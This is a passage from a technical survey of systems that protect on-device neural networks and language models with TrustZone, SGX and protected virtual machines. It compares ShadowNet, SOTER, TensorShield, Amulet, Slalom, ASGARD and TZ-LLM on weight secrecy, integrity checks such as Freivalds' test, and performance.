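A live demonstration with MobileNets slowed from six images per second to 2.5, mostly because 37 MB of fresh random numbers had to be loaded for each image. For ResNet-44, more of the delay came from switching between the two worlds, which happens 44 times per image. Although the design is meant to use an accelerator, the board's GPU shortened the protected runs by only 9% to 13% for three of the networks and lengthened them by 12% for ResNet-44. Even without protection, this GPU was only about twice as fast as the processor, and setting up a new GPU job for each layer offset much of that advantage. The design also needed more secure memory, so the researchers increased it from 16 to 64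 MB.

*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler disguise. It multiplies all the weights of an operation by one secret number and later divides the result by it. This also works for ReLU, because scaling by a positive number does not change which values are negative. On average, SOTER sends 80% of the eligible operations to the GPU. The team tested it on a server with a desktop graphics card and Intel SGX, a TEE for PC and server processors. It cut the running time by up to 72.6% compared with running the whole network in SGX, and the classifier VGG19 took 45 milliseconds per image. These times do not apply to phones, where the GPU is much weaker and the TEE works differently.

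### How attackers recovered the disguised weights

Developers often start from a public model and retrain it, a practice Huang and Chen exploited in their attacks on Android apps. Many of the private weights therefore still resemble public ones. Two later protection systems, *TEESlice* and *GroupCover*, each came with an attack that uses this kind of similarity. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes both attacks. The one in the TEESlice paper, *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), compares the distribution of disguised weights with that of a public model. The GroupCover attack searches for similar filters and groups them to reverse the disguise.

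The formulas show why such attacks are feasible. SOTER multiplies the weights by a secret number, which leaves the ratios between them unchanged. If the secret number is 2, weights of 3 and 4 become 6 and 8. An attacker can match these ratios against the public model. ShadowNet's masks hide the ratios, but the masks are among the 76 filters that the accelerator receives. To undo the disguise on one filter, the attacker has to subtract the right mask from it. There are only 76 × 75 = 5,700 ways to subtract one filter from another, and a public model helps the attacker recognise the differences that look like real filters.

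ShadowNet includes a proof that an attacker who sees a disguised filter cannot tell which of many possible originals is the true one. The proof holds only if all the originals were equally likely before the attacker saw the disguised filter, but a public parent model makes some far more likely than others.

An attacker who recovers the weights also gains the full access that made adversarial inputs so effective in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so breaking the disguise weakens integrity too.

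In response, GroupCover disguises the linear layers more randomly and keeps the non-linear ones in the TEE. TEESlice separates private weights from public ones before training, so the private weights don't need a disguise. The developer inserts small pieces called slices into a public model and trains only the slices. The slices then contain everything the network learns from private data, and they run in the TEE while the accelerator runs the public part.

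TEESlice cannot protect a finished model without retraining it, which can raise or lower its accuracy. In tests by Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.7% with TEESlice, while ResNet-18's fell from 95.3% to 93.5%. The separation also does not protect the public part of the model from manipulation. The public weights do not need to be secret, but changing them still changes the numbers that reach the slices.

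### TensorShield: hiding the weights that matter most

TensorShield also reduces the work done in the TEE, but it starts from a finished model. It scores each tensor, or block of weights, on how much the block helped reduce the error in training and how far the parts of the image that influence it differ from those that influence the same block in the public model. A block that matters but closely resembles its public counterpart gets a low score, since an attacker could use the public one instead.

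TensorShield simulates a theft to decide how many blocks to hide. The simulated attacker fills a copy of the public model with all the unprotected private weights and trains it on the victim model's outputs for a small set of images. TensorShield hides blocks until the copy is at most one percentage point more accurate than a copy made with the whole model hidden. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough. Hiding the last four layers, as DarkneTZ would, covered more than 85% of the weights and gave worse protection.

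The hidden blocks run either in the TEE or, in disguise, on the GPU, whichever is faster. Sun, Jiang and colleagues report the following times for ResNet-18 on a HiKey 960:

| Image size | Whole network in the TEE (Occlumency) | GroupCover | TensorShield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32×32 | 0.299 s | 0.926 s | 0.124 s |
| 128×128 | 1.368 s | 1.083 s | 0.628 s |
| 224×224 | 3.821 s | Out of memory | 0.863 s |

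Across all tests on this board, TensorShield was on average 5.85 times as fast as GroupCover, and at best 25.35 times. In the table, it was 7.5 times as fast for the smallest images and 1.7 times as fast for the middle size. For the smallest images, GroupCover took three times as long as running everything in the TEE, because adding and removing the random numbers alone took 0.4 seconds. Splitting a network can therefore make it slower on a phone with a weak GPU.

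TensorShield used 59% less energy than GroupCover on average, and 7% more than the unprotected network on the GPU. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, which has no usable GPU for this purpose, it used 61% more energy than the unprotected network.

The evidence for its security comes from simulated attacks with a limited number of queries, so a better attack could extract more. If 8% of the weights are hidden, the other 92% are stored in plain form in memory that Linux can write to, so an attacker can change them even if stealing them is of little use.

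### Amulet: the whole disguised network on the GPU

With Amulet, by contrast, Mao and colleagues moved even the non-linear layers out of the TEE. Amulet disguises a weight matrix *W* by multiplying it by secret matrices on both sides. The secret matrix at the end of one layer cancels the one at the start of the next, so the data stay disguised from layer to layer. Before each ReLU, the GPU replaces this disguise with one that only shuffles the values and multiplies them by positive numbers, because ReLU preserves that kind of disguise. The TEE is needed only twice per inference, to disguise the input and to recover the output.

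On a laptop with Intel SGX and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected networks, which ranged from ResNet-18 to the language model GPT-2. It was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in SGX and about 2.2 times as fast as TSQP, an earlier system that disguises the weights of quantized networks. The evaluation did not include a phone, where Amulet's larger models and preparation time would matter. The disguised ResNet-152 takes up 677 MB instead of 223 MB. Amulet also needs new random material for every inference, which took 0.7 seconds to prepare for the smallest GPT-2. The latency figures exclude this time because a device can prepare the material while idle.

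Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the GPU learns nothing about the weights. That seems too strong, because ReLU has to act on the true signs, so anyone who controls the GPU can count how many of a layer's values are positive. This count reveals far less than the weights themselves would, and an attacker with a public model to compare against would find Amulet's disguise much harder to undo than ShadowNet's or SOTER's.

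### Freivalds' check: catching a wrong result

None of these disguises lets the TEE check whether the accelerator calculated correctly. If an attacker adds an error *e* to a value that ShadowNet's accelerator returns, the TEE removes the mask, divides by *λ* and gets *w · x + e/λ*. The attacker does not know *λ* and so cannot control the exact size of the resulting error, but the TEE still passes the wrong value to the next layer.

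The TEE could repeat the whole calculation, but then the accelerator would be pointless. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, used a much cheaper test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a linear layer has the weight matrix *W*, its inputs form the columns of a matrix *X*, and the accelerator returns a matrix *Y* that should equal *WX*. Before any input arrives, the TEE draws a random vector *r*, keeps it secret, and computes *rᵀW*. When the accelerator returns *Y*, the TEE tests whether

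*rᵀY = (rᵀW)X*

A correct result always passes, because *rᵀ(WX)* and *(rᵀW)X* are the same product. To see how often a wrong result passes, let *D = Y − WX* be the error. The test then passes only if *rᵀD = 0*. Since *Y* is wrong, *D* has at least one column *d* with an entry *dₖ* that is not zero, and for this column the condition is

*r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₘdₘ = 0*

If every entry of *r* except *rₖ* is fixed, only one value of *rₖ* can satisfy the equation, because *dₖ* is not zero. If the TEE drew *rₖ* at random from *S* possible values, the chance that it drew this one is at most 1/*S*. With *k* independent vectors, a wrong result passes every test with probability at most 1/*Sᵏ*.

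Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, with the rows of *W* being (1, 2) and (3, 4). For the input *x* = (5, 6), the correct output is

*Wx* = (1·5 + 2·6, 3·5 + 4·6) = (17, 39)

Let the secret vector be *r* = (2, 7). The TEE computes *rᵀW* in advance:

*rᵀW* = (2·1 + 7·3, 2·2 + 7·4) = (23, 32)

When the input arrives, the TEE computes (*rᵀW*)*x* = 23·5 + 32·6 = 307. The correct output, (17, 39), gives 2·17 + 7·39 = 307 and passes. If the accelerator returns (17, 40) instead, the TEE gets 2·17 + 7·40 = 314 and rejects the result. But the wrong output (24, 37) also passes, because 2·24 + 7·37 = 307. An attacker who knew *r* could construct such an output, so *r* must stay in the TEE.

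The saving grows with the size of the layer. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 multiplications for one input vector. The check needs 1,024 for *rᵀy* and 1,024 for *(rᵀW)x*, or 2,048, which is 512 times fewer. Computing *rᵀW* in advance takes as many multiplications as running the layer once, but the TEE can reuse it as long as the weights stay the same and *r* stays secret. Each reuse gives an attacker another chance to get a wrong result accepted, so the bound on the error probability grows in proportion to the number of checks.

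The argument requires exact arithmetic, but floating-point numbers are rounded, so even a correctly computed result could fail the check. Slalom therefore converts weights and inputs to whole numbers and calculates modulo a prime just below 2²⁴, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points. It draws each entry of *r* from about 2²⁰ values and checks every layer twice, so a wrong result has a chance of about 1 in 2⁴⁰ of passing at each layer. For a network with 50 layers, the chance that a wrong calculation passes is below 1 in 22 billion.

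The check detects a wrong *Y* whether the cause is a changed weight on the accelerator, altered driver code or a faulty chip. The TEE must compute *rᵀW* from the genuine weights, so it still has to verify the model file when loading it. The check also covers only linear layers, so Slalom runs the non-linear ones in the TEE. These make up about 1.5% of the computation for the classifier VGG16.

Slalom exposes the weights to the accelerator, though it can hide the inputs in a separate step. Its aim is therefore nearly the opposite of ShadowNet's, which is to hide the weights.

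Tramèr and Boneh measured Slalom on a desktop with Intel SGX and an Nvidia Titan XP graphics card. With integrity checks but without hiding inputs, it processed up to 20.3 times as many images per second as SGX alone for VGG16, and 3.6 times as many for standard MobileNet. The gain for VGG16 was large partly because the network's 500 MB of weights far exceeded SGX's protected memory, while the data for the checks took up only 36 MB. A phone would gain less, because the GPU on ShadowNet's board was only about twice as fast as the processor, and the 36 MB of check data exceeds that board's usual 14 MB for TEE programs.

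### Which of the systems check the accelerator

Like Slalom, SOTER checks the GPU's results, using test inputs with known outputs. The TEE computes in advance the correct outputs for ten random inputs to each operation that it sends to the GPU. During inference, it mixes several of these inputs in random proportions to make a new test input. It mixes the corresponding stored outputs in the same proportions to get the correct output without running the operation. The TEE then sends the test input to the GPU together with the real data and compares the GPU's output with the correct one. Shen and colleagues report that ten of these tests catch a manipulation with 99.9% probability. The check takes 10% to 12% of the total time.

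This works only as long as an attacker cannot tell the questions from the real data. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) showed that an attacker can. The TEE makes every question by mixing the same ten fixed vectors, so the questions all lie in one ten-dimensional space, while the data around them may have thousands of dimensions. Because real data vary from one inference to the next, the attacker can find this space by looking for what separate batches of traffic have in common. The attacker can then answer the questions correctly and falsify everything else. The same attack gets past the integrity protection in TSQP. It does not apply to Freivalds' check, which tests the real output and never sends *r* to the accelerator.

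| System | Measured on | Check on results from outside the TEE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline Model Guard | HiKey 960 | Not needed, since the whole network is inside |
| DarkneTZ | HiKey 960 | None |
| ShadowNet | HiKey 960 | None |
| TensorShield | HiKey 960, Raspberry Pi 3B+ | Claimed, but with no method described |
| Amulet | Laptop with SGX | None |
| Slalom | Desktop computer with SGX | Freivalds' check on linear layers |
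| SOTER | Server with SGX | Test questions, which the 2026 attack can recognise |

None of the split systems measured on phone-class hardware has a documented integrity check. The ShadowNet paper leaves integrity out of its threat model and refers readers to Slalom. The TensorShield paper states in its threat model that the system detects changed parameters and results, but the design has no step that does this.

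Freivalds' check could in principle be added to ShadowNet, because the disguised layers are still linear and their weights are fixed. The TEE already handles the data between layers, so the check would need no extra switches between worlds. But ShadowNet uses floating point and would first have to be converted to exact arithmetic. Many phone networks already use 8-bit integers, which would help. However, the check needs each layer's exact sums, and NPUs usually round these back to 8 bits before returning them.

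Even a verified result is safe only while it stays in the TEE, for instance when the TEE itself uses a face recognition result to unlock a key. ASGARD, by Moon and colleagues, brings the NPU inside the protected side, which reduces the need for a separate check on the accelerator.

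## ASGARD: running the NPU inside a protected virtual machine

ASGARD gives a protected virtual machine direct control of the phone's NPU, so a whole network can run inside a TEE at close to full speed. Moon and colleagues presented it in February 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. Several earlier systems had tried to protect an accelerator with TrustZone, and their drawbacks explain much of ASGARD's design.

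### SecDeep: taking the accelerator away from Android

Software controls a GPU or NPU by writing to its registers, which appear as memory addresses. *SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) placed the registers of the accelerator and the sensors in secure memory at start-up. A kernel that cannot reach those addresses cannot start a job on the accelerator or read the sensors.

Unusually, SecDeep treats the model as public. It aims to keep the user's data secret and to protect the integrity of the model and the inference code. SecDeep keeps the trusted code small by putting in the TEE only the functions that handle the actual data values. The model and the functions that need only the size and type of the data, for instance to configure the GPU, stay outside.

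A checker in the TEE protects the parts left outside it. When the code and the model load, the checker compares their hashes with reference values. It also makes the kernel's page tables read-only, so Linux can change them only through the TEE, which blocks any change that would give Linux access to the checked memory. Linux therefore cannot alter the code after the check. The prototype used MD5 to hash the model and SHA-1 to hash the code, and both functions are outdated. Researchers can construct two different files with the same hash under either function, so a dishonest supplier could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one that pass the same check.

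On a HiKey 960, SecDeep was 16 to 172 times as fast as inference without acceleration. That baseline is very slow because it does not even use the processor's vector instructions, which compute several values at once. With those instructions, the unprotected processor was faster than SecDeep's GPU version on six of the seven networks. SecDeep also took three to five times as long as the unprotected GPU. Liu and colleagues had to simulate secure access to the GPU because its driver was not fully open source, so a TEE did not actually control the GPU they timed.

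Permanent assignment takes the accelerator away from ordinary apps, and a phone also needs its GPU to draw the screen. SecDeep's secure world can grant individual requests from Linux to use the accelerator, but all ordinary use then depends on the TEE. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how permanently reserving memory affects other programs, but not how losing the NPU affects them. On a board with 16 GB of memory, reserving 8 GB for a protected language model cut a database's throughput by 43%.

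### GPUReplay and StrongBox: borrowing the GPU

A neural network usually sends the GPU the same jobs for every input, unlike a game, which generates new ones all the time. *GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2021) uses this regularity to avoid putting a GPU driver in the TEE. The developer runs the network once with the normal GPU software and records the register accesses, memory contents and interrupts. On the phone, a 50 KB program in the TEE replays the recording with new input, while the secure monitor switches the GPU between worlds. The TEE therefore doesn't need to contain any of the 48 MB runtime included in the normal software for Arm's Mali GPUs.

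Across the systems Park and Lin tested, execution took between 68% less and 15% more time than with the normal software. But the TEE can run only networks that the developer has recorded, and a recording normally works on just one GPU model and firmware version. *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (2021) describes how to make recordings for many devices by running the GPU software in a cloud virtual machine that works with the phone's own GPU.

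*StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) leaves the driver in Linux and locks the GPU only while a protected job runs. After the driver prepares the job, the secure monitor blocks Linux from accessing the GPU's registers and the job's memory. Before starting the job, the monitor checks the GPU's page table and uses message authentication codes to verify the job's code and data. It also checks the order of the jobs and signs the results. StrongBox thus protects integrity more thoroughly than most of the split systems.

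On an Arm Juno R2 development board, StrongBox added 2.80% to the running time of LeNet-5, 8.48% to SqueezeNet and 19.67% to MobileNet. Protecting and verifying the weights took more than half of the extra time for MobileNet. Moon and colleagues object that StrongBox adds accelerator code to the secure monitor, where a flaw endangers the whole phone. They also note that manufacturers run their own closed firmware there. StrongBox also needs exclusive use of second-stage address translation, so the prototype cannot run directly on a device that already has a hypervisor, such as an Android phone with pKVM.

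### From start-up to a loaded model

ASGARD makes its changes in pKVM, Android's small trusted hypervisor, and leaves the secure monitor and the vendor's NPU driver as they are. A protected virtual machine can run Linux, so the driver works inside it without a rewrite. Moon and colleagues describe the following sequence:

1. The bootloader verifies the kernel image, which includes the hypervisor, and a file that lists the addresses of the chip's hardware. Before Android can interfere, the hypervisor takes ownership of the NPU's reset control and of the registers of every IOMMU.
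2. Android loads a small Linux system into a new protected virtual machine. The machine starts only if the model's provider has signed this system and the phone is still locked by its manufacturer. The platform gives the machine one key for attestation and another for encrypting stored data.
3. On the first start, the machine uses the attestation key to identify itself to the provider's server, which then sends the model over an encrypted and authenticated connection. The machine later encrypts the model with its storage key and saves it in ordinary flash storage for the next start.
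4. The machine asks the hypervisor for the NPU.
5. An app sends an input through memory that Android and the machine share. The machine runs the network and returns the label.

A repackaged app cannot substitute an altered model during this sequence, because the model comes from the provider's server. The saved copy has weaker protection. Moon and colleagues describe the storage key as a way to keep the model secret, but they don't specify a message authentication code or a version counter. Android could therefore undo a model update by returning an older encrypted copy.

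### Handing over the NPU

When a protected machine requests the NPU, the hypervisor checks that the machine's configuration includes it and that no other protected machine is using it. The hypervisor then moves the NPU's registers, which occupy four 4 KB pages, from Android's second-stage table to the machine's. From then on, only that machine can send jobs to the NPU. The hypervisor also arranges for the machine to receive the NPU's interrupts, which tell the driver that a job has finished.

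The hypervisor sets the NPU's IOMMU to allow access to the protected virtual machine's memory, so the NPU can read the weights and write its results. It blocks all other peripherals from that memory through their own IOMMUs.

ASGARD gives the NPU access to the virtual machine's whole memory instead of individual buffers. This keeps the hypervisor's interface small, but a faulty NPU could then overwrite the virtual machine's code as well as its data. Android also keeps control of the IOMMUs' power supply. This is safe on the RK3588S, the Rockchip processor that Moon and colleagues used, because each IOMMU shares its power and clock with the peripheral whose memory access it restricts, so Android cannot turn off the NPU's IOMMU and leave the NPU running. Developers would have to check this on any other chip.

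The hypervisor resets the NPU between users so that nothing remains in it. On the RK3588S, the reset clears the NPU's registers. Moon and colleagues also disabled the NPU's optional internal memory, where parts of a model could otherwise remain. They could not reload the NPU's firmware because the chip has no interface for doing so.

Resetting the NPU when the protected machine releases it protects secrecy, while resetting it when the machine acquires it protects integrity, since Android may have left it in a harmful state. The design calls for a reset at every switch, but the paper's timings include one only on release. If the prototype does not reset the NPU on acquisition, state left by Android could affect a protected inference.

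In ASGARD, acquiring and releasing the NPU each took less than 0.04 milliseconds, so a virtual machine can return it to other apps between inferences. FlexServe also uses second-stage page tables to lend out an NPU, but it lends the NPU to a program in TrustZone's secure world, and each switch takes 0.21 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues kept the driver in the normal world and isolated it from Android during protected jobs.

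Android can take back the NPU and memory from ASGARD's virtual machine at any time. The hypervisor first wipes the memory and removes the virtual machine's access. The virtual machine then detects the loss of the NPU through a timeout in the NPU driver and stops the inference.

### A smaller trusted image

Running the vendor's driver unchanged means trusting a whole Linux system inside the protected virtual machine. Moon and colleagues started from the kernel of Microdroid, Google's small Android system for protected virtual machines, and turned off 471 of its 915 configuration options. They also removed command-line tools and made the inference program the first and only application.

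| Part of the image | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel, including its part of the NPU driver | 17.533 MB | 7.936 MB |
| Inference program, libraries and user part of the NPU driver | 10.479 MB | 9.503 MB |
| Total | 28.012 MB | 17.439 MB |

The totals exclude the model's weights. The largest remaining item outside the kernel, at 5.61 MB, is the inference runtime together with the user part of the vendor's driver. Outsiders cannot easily inspect that part of the driver because it is closed-source. For comparison, Moon and colleagues cite 1.5 MB for the TrustZone operating system on Google's Pixel XL and 0.21 MB for the one on Samsung's Galaxy S7, though neither can run the NPU driver.

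Size is only a rough guide to risk. Moon and colleagues kept a feature that makes it harder to hijack the kernel's code, although it added 3.258 MB. They also removed some barriers between programs and the kernel, reasoning that the only program in the machine already has access to the model. That is reasonable for secrecy, but removing the barriers makes it easier for an attacker who takes over the inference program to take over the kernel too.

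The hypervisor grew from about 12,000 lines of code to a little over 14,000, mostly because of the IOMMU driver. Keeping power and clock management in Android avoided adding another 13,000 lines.

### Fewer exits to Android

Exits, which are switches from the protected machine to Android, slow inference down because the NPU does not support every operation in a network. When the NPU reaches an unsupported operation, it sends an interrupt and the CPU takes over. Android receives the interrupt first, and passing it to the protected machine takes 3.7 times as long as passing it to an ordinary driver.

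ASGARD reduces the number of interrupts by reordering operations. Suppose a network has two parallel branches, each consisting of an NPU operation followed by a processor operation. If the phone runs one branch and then the other, the NPU hands over to the processor twice, but if it runs both NPU operations first, only one handover is needed. ASGARD's planning program schedules operations of one kind until no more have their inputs ready, then switches to the other kind. Every operation still receives the same inputs, so the network's output does not change.

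Moon and colleagues tested six networks on a board with the RK3588S. They gave the protected virtual machine one processor core and 512 MB of memory, which Android could not use in the meantime. The percentages compare each network's running time with its running time without protection on the NPU.

| Network | Exits, normal order | Exits, new order | Time, normal order | Time, new order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
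| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | +1.39% | No change |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | +2.62% | No change |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | +3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | +2.11% | +0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | +15.16% | +6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | +33.88% | +3.26% |

SSD-MobileNetV1, which finds objects in images, ran slightly faster with protection than without it because only the protected version used the new order, which needs fewer handovers. An unprotected version with the new order would probably be the fastest, but Moon and colleagues do not report that combination.

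The Lite Transformer encoder, which processes text, fared worst. It still had 16 exits with the new order, and these add significant overhead to an inference that takes less than about 3 milliseconds. The two image classifiers gained nothing from the new order but had little overhead to begin with.

In a separate test that included handing over the NPU, MobileNetV1 took 2.01% longer than without protection and ran 4.3 times as fast as in the researchers' simulation of ShadowNet. These figures exclude the time spent passing messages between Android and the protected machine, which would slow ShadowNet down more because it switches more often. The new order did not increase peak memory use. Moon and colleagues did not measure energy use, and none of their networks approached the size of a current language model.

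### From theft to tampering

Moon and colleagues analyze ASGARD's security through a written argument about six kinds of attack on the model's secrecy. Their experiments measure only size and speed, and they did not try to change a protected model's answer.

Much of the argument applies to tampering too, because the tables that block reads also block writes. While the virtual machine holds the NPU, Android cannot alter the loaded weights, the inference code or the driver, or submit its own jobs to the NPU. A hostile kernel therefore cannot directly falsify the NPU's arithmetic, an attack that Freivalds' check would otherwise have to detect.

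Interrupts are a gap in this protection. Android delivers them, so it can send a false one while the NPU is still working. The driver may then treat the job as finished and start the next operation on incomplete results. Moon and colleagues think it would be hard to leak weights this way. The threat to integrity is more direct, because the network can return a wrong label even though its weights and code are intact. The researchers suggest that the hypervisor could check that interrupts are genuine, as the Devlore system does, but they did not build this. It is unknown how much control an attacker could have over the wrong answer.

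Android's control of the NPU's clock may cause similar trouble, because an unsuitable clock speed can make a chip miscalculate. Moon and colleagues discuss clock control only as a way to slow the NPU and observe it more closely.

An attacker who controls Android can also change the photograph or the label outside the virtual machine. A banking app could then receive "face recognised" even if the protected network had rejected the face. The attacker can suppress interrupts, take back the NPU or never start the virtual machine. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit on inputs and outputs for FlexServe, though another program in the secure world can call FlexServe without relying on an Android app. ASGARD's virtual machine could in principle sign its results for a remote server, which would protect the label in transit but would not show that the photograph was real.

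Hiding the weights again makes adversarial inputs harder to find. ASGARD also returns only labels, without confidence scores, which gives an attacker less information. But the timing of interrupts can reveal which operations the network contains, which could help an attacker identify the public model it was derived from and build a surrogate.

### What ASGARD has to trust

Like standard pKVM, ASGARD depends on a sound hypervisor and a sound secure world, so TrustZone remains in the trusted computing base even though the model has moved out of it. ASGARD would depend on TrustZone even more closely on the Pixel 6, where Moon and colleagues found that resetting the accelerator requires a request to Trusty, the secure world's operating system.

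ASGARD's security depends on the NPU computing correctly, accessing only the memory its IOMMU allows, and clearing its state when the hypervisor resets it. The RK3588S has no mechanism to prove any of this, and an accelerator with its own attestation would provide better evidence. The vendor's driver inside the virtual machine must also be sound, since a flaw there could expose the model or change its outputs even if the hypervisor works correctly.

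Moon and colleagues exclude physical attacks, which pKVM does not protect against. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture could encrypt the virtual machine's memory and shield it from the secure world, but ASGARD was designed to protect models on the older processors already in use.

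## TZ-LLM: running a language model inside TrustZone

All the networks in the ASGARD tests fitted into a virtual machine with 512 MB of memory, but a language model for a phone needs several gigabytes. TZ-LLM runs such a model entirely in TrustZone's secure world and lets it use the NPU. Wang and colleagues presented it as a defence against theft of the weights at EuroSys, a computer systems conference, in April 2026.

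TZ-LLM's main example is Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta whose 8 GB of weights far exceed the secure world's usual 10 to 32 MB of memory. Reserving 8 GB for the secure world at start-up would permanently take half the memory from Android on the four recent phones tested in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026), which each had 16 GB. TZ-LLM instead borrows memory from Linux when a prompt arrives and returns it later.

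### Three minutes to the first word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). The time to first token is the delay between sending the prompt and getting the first token of output, including prefill and any loading before it.

Wang and colleagues first timed Llama-3-8B in a TEE without any of their improvements. They used a 512-token prompt on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a board with a Rockchip 3588 processor and 16 GB of memory.

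| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Set up the inference program and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | 2.31 s |
| Obtain secure memory for the weights | 4.18 s |
| Obtain secure memory for intermediate results | 0.17 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | 4.05 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.89 s |
| Process the prompt on the main processor | 164.56 s |

The cold start, which is every step before the last, takes 11.6 of the total 176 seconds, or 7%, so faster loading alone would hardly help.

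Loading matters much more with the NPU. Wang and colleagues measured a 12.5-fold gain in prefill speed for this model, which would cut prefill from 164.6 seconds to about 13.2. The total would then be 24.8 seconds, with the cold start taking 47% of it. The NPU speeds up decoding only about 1.3-fold, because processing one token at a time does not keep it busy.

### Growing and shrinking secure memory

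Obtaining memory takes 4.2 seconds because a secure region must be one unbroken stretch. Linux can reserve such a stretch at start-up and let apps use it until the TEE needs it, provided that their data there can be moved. Linux then has to copy that data elsewhere, and the delay depends on how full the memory is. Wu and colleagues measured 6.4 seconds for 8 GB on a similar board when other programs were using another 8 GB.

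TZ-LLM does not wait for the whole 8 GB. It extends the secure region block by block:

1. Linux clears the block of memory directly after the current end of the region and reports its address. The TEE checks that the block really is adjacent.
2. Linux reads encrypted weights from storage into the block, which is still ordinary memory.
3. The TEE moves the end of the secure region past the block, which shuts Linux out.
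4. The TEE decrypts the weights.

Reading directly into the final location avoids copying the data a second time. The TEE returns memory by wiping the last block and moving the end of the region back. One region holds only the weights. A second holds the intermediate results and the key-value cache, which stores the model's data about earlier tokens and grows with every token of the answer.

### Loading while computing

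A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, one layer after another, so the TEE can prepare the next weights while the NPU is still computing with earlier ones. TZ-LLM calls this pipelined restoration.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. If the work were spread evenly over them, obtaining memory for a layer, reading it and decrypting it would take about 0.29 seconds, and computing it on the NPU would take about 0.41 seconds. Doing these steps one after the other would take 22.3 seconds for the whole model. If the TEE prepares each layer while the NPU computes the previous one, only preparing the first layer adds to the computing time, and the total falls to about 13.5 seconds.

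The real saving is smaller because the main processor must both prepare the weights, by moving data out of the way and decrypting them, and compute the parts of each layer that do not run on the NPU. TZ-LLM gives priority to computation and, when none is ready, prepares the weights that the model will need soonest. It splits this preparation into small pieces so that it can interrupt the work as soon as a computation becomes ready. Overlapping preparation with computation shortened the time to first token by up to 31.7%, and the interruptions shortened it by up to another 16.2%. With a fifth of the weights already in memory, the time was within about 10% of the theoretical minimum.

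TZ-LLM shortens start-up in two further ways. It saves the state of the inference program after set-up and restores it for each prompt, which avoids most of the 2.3 seconds in the table. It can also keep the weights of the first layers, which the next prompt needs first, in secure memory between prompts. These weights stay in one contiguous block because the TEE releases memory from the end.

The method works less well for models that use only some of their weights, such as mixture-of-experts models. These use a few of their many sub-networks for each token, but TZ-LLM loads them all.

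### Sharing the NPU between two worlds

A developer could share the NPU with ordinary apps by putting a full driver in each world and switching between them, but that would add more than 60,000 lines of code to the TEE. Restarting a driver at each switch also takes 32 milliseconds, and these delays would add up because a language model submits many NPU jobs for every token.

TZ-LLM leaves the full driver in Linux, where it manages power, clock frequency and the queue of jobs. The TEE contains only about 1,000 lines, which prepare a job in secure memory, start it and respond when it finishes. When the model needs the NPU, this small driver places an empty "shadow" job in Linux's queue. Once the shadow job's turn comes, Linux calls the TEE, which takes over the NPU:

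1. The TEE blocks Linux from the NPU's control registers and directs the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
2. It waits until any job that Linux started earlier has finished.
3. It allows the NPU to access the secure memory that holds the job.
4. It starts the job, waits for the interrupt that marks its end, and returns the NPU to Linux.

The TEE must wait for the earlier job to finish before opening secure memory, because Linux could otherwise use that job to copy or overwrite the weights.

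The small driver runs without the privileges of the TEE kernel, so a flaw in it should not expose other trusted applications. Wang and colleagues added only 112 lines to the kernel, which had about 17,000. The trusted computing base is larger than the kernel and driver, though, because it also includes the inference program llama.cpp and the part of OpenSSL that decrypts the weights.

### What the protection costs

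Wang and colleagues tested four models with between 1.1 and 8 billion weights, each using one byte per weight. The prompts came from UltraChat (conversations), PersonaChat (summaries of chats) and DroidTask (operating apps on a phone). A separate program filled much of the remaining memory so that Linux had to move data. The table compares TZ-LLM with three other versions.

| Version for comparison | What it contains | Time to first token with TZ-LLM | Decoding speed with TZ-LLM |
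| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain TEE | Model in the secure world, main processor only, full cold start for each prompt | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% higher |
| Unprotected, weights in storage | Model in the normal world with the NPU, loading overlapped with computing, no decryption | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% lower |
| Unprotected, weights in memory | Model in the normal world with the NPU, all weights loaded in advance | 8.1–21.2% longer for PersonaChat and DroidTask | 1.3–4.9% lower |

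The second row gives the fairest estimate of the overhead of protection, because both versions start without the weights in memory. The third shows the delay added by not keeping the model loaded. For UltraChat, whose prompts are short, Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times relative to the version that keeps the model loaded. Short prompts need little computation, so less of the loading can overlap with it. With a 32-token prompt, Llama-3-8B would need roughly a sixteenth of the 13.2 seconds of computing, or less than a second, but reading the weights would still take 4 seconds.

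The figures of 5.2% and 28.3% are averages over many prompts. In tests with fixed prompt lengths, the overhead compared with the unprotected version with weights in storage was 2.5% to 22.3% for 32 tokens, 22.2% to 55.3% for 128 tokens and 10.2% to 15.2% for 512 tokens. The overhead is highest for medium-length prompts because the main processor becomes the bottleneck. With short prompts, it is idle part of the time while the weights load, and with long ones, much of its extra work happens while the NPU is computing.

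Evaluators reproduced TZ-LLM's results, according to sysartifacts, which publishes the results of the conference's checks on submitted code. Wang and colleagues submitted only claims about speed for this check. Their list gives the version with weights in memory as the baseline for the 5.2% to 28.3% range, probably by mistake, since the main text gives separate figures for that version.

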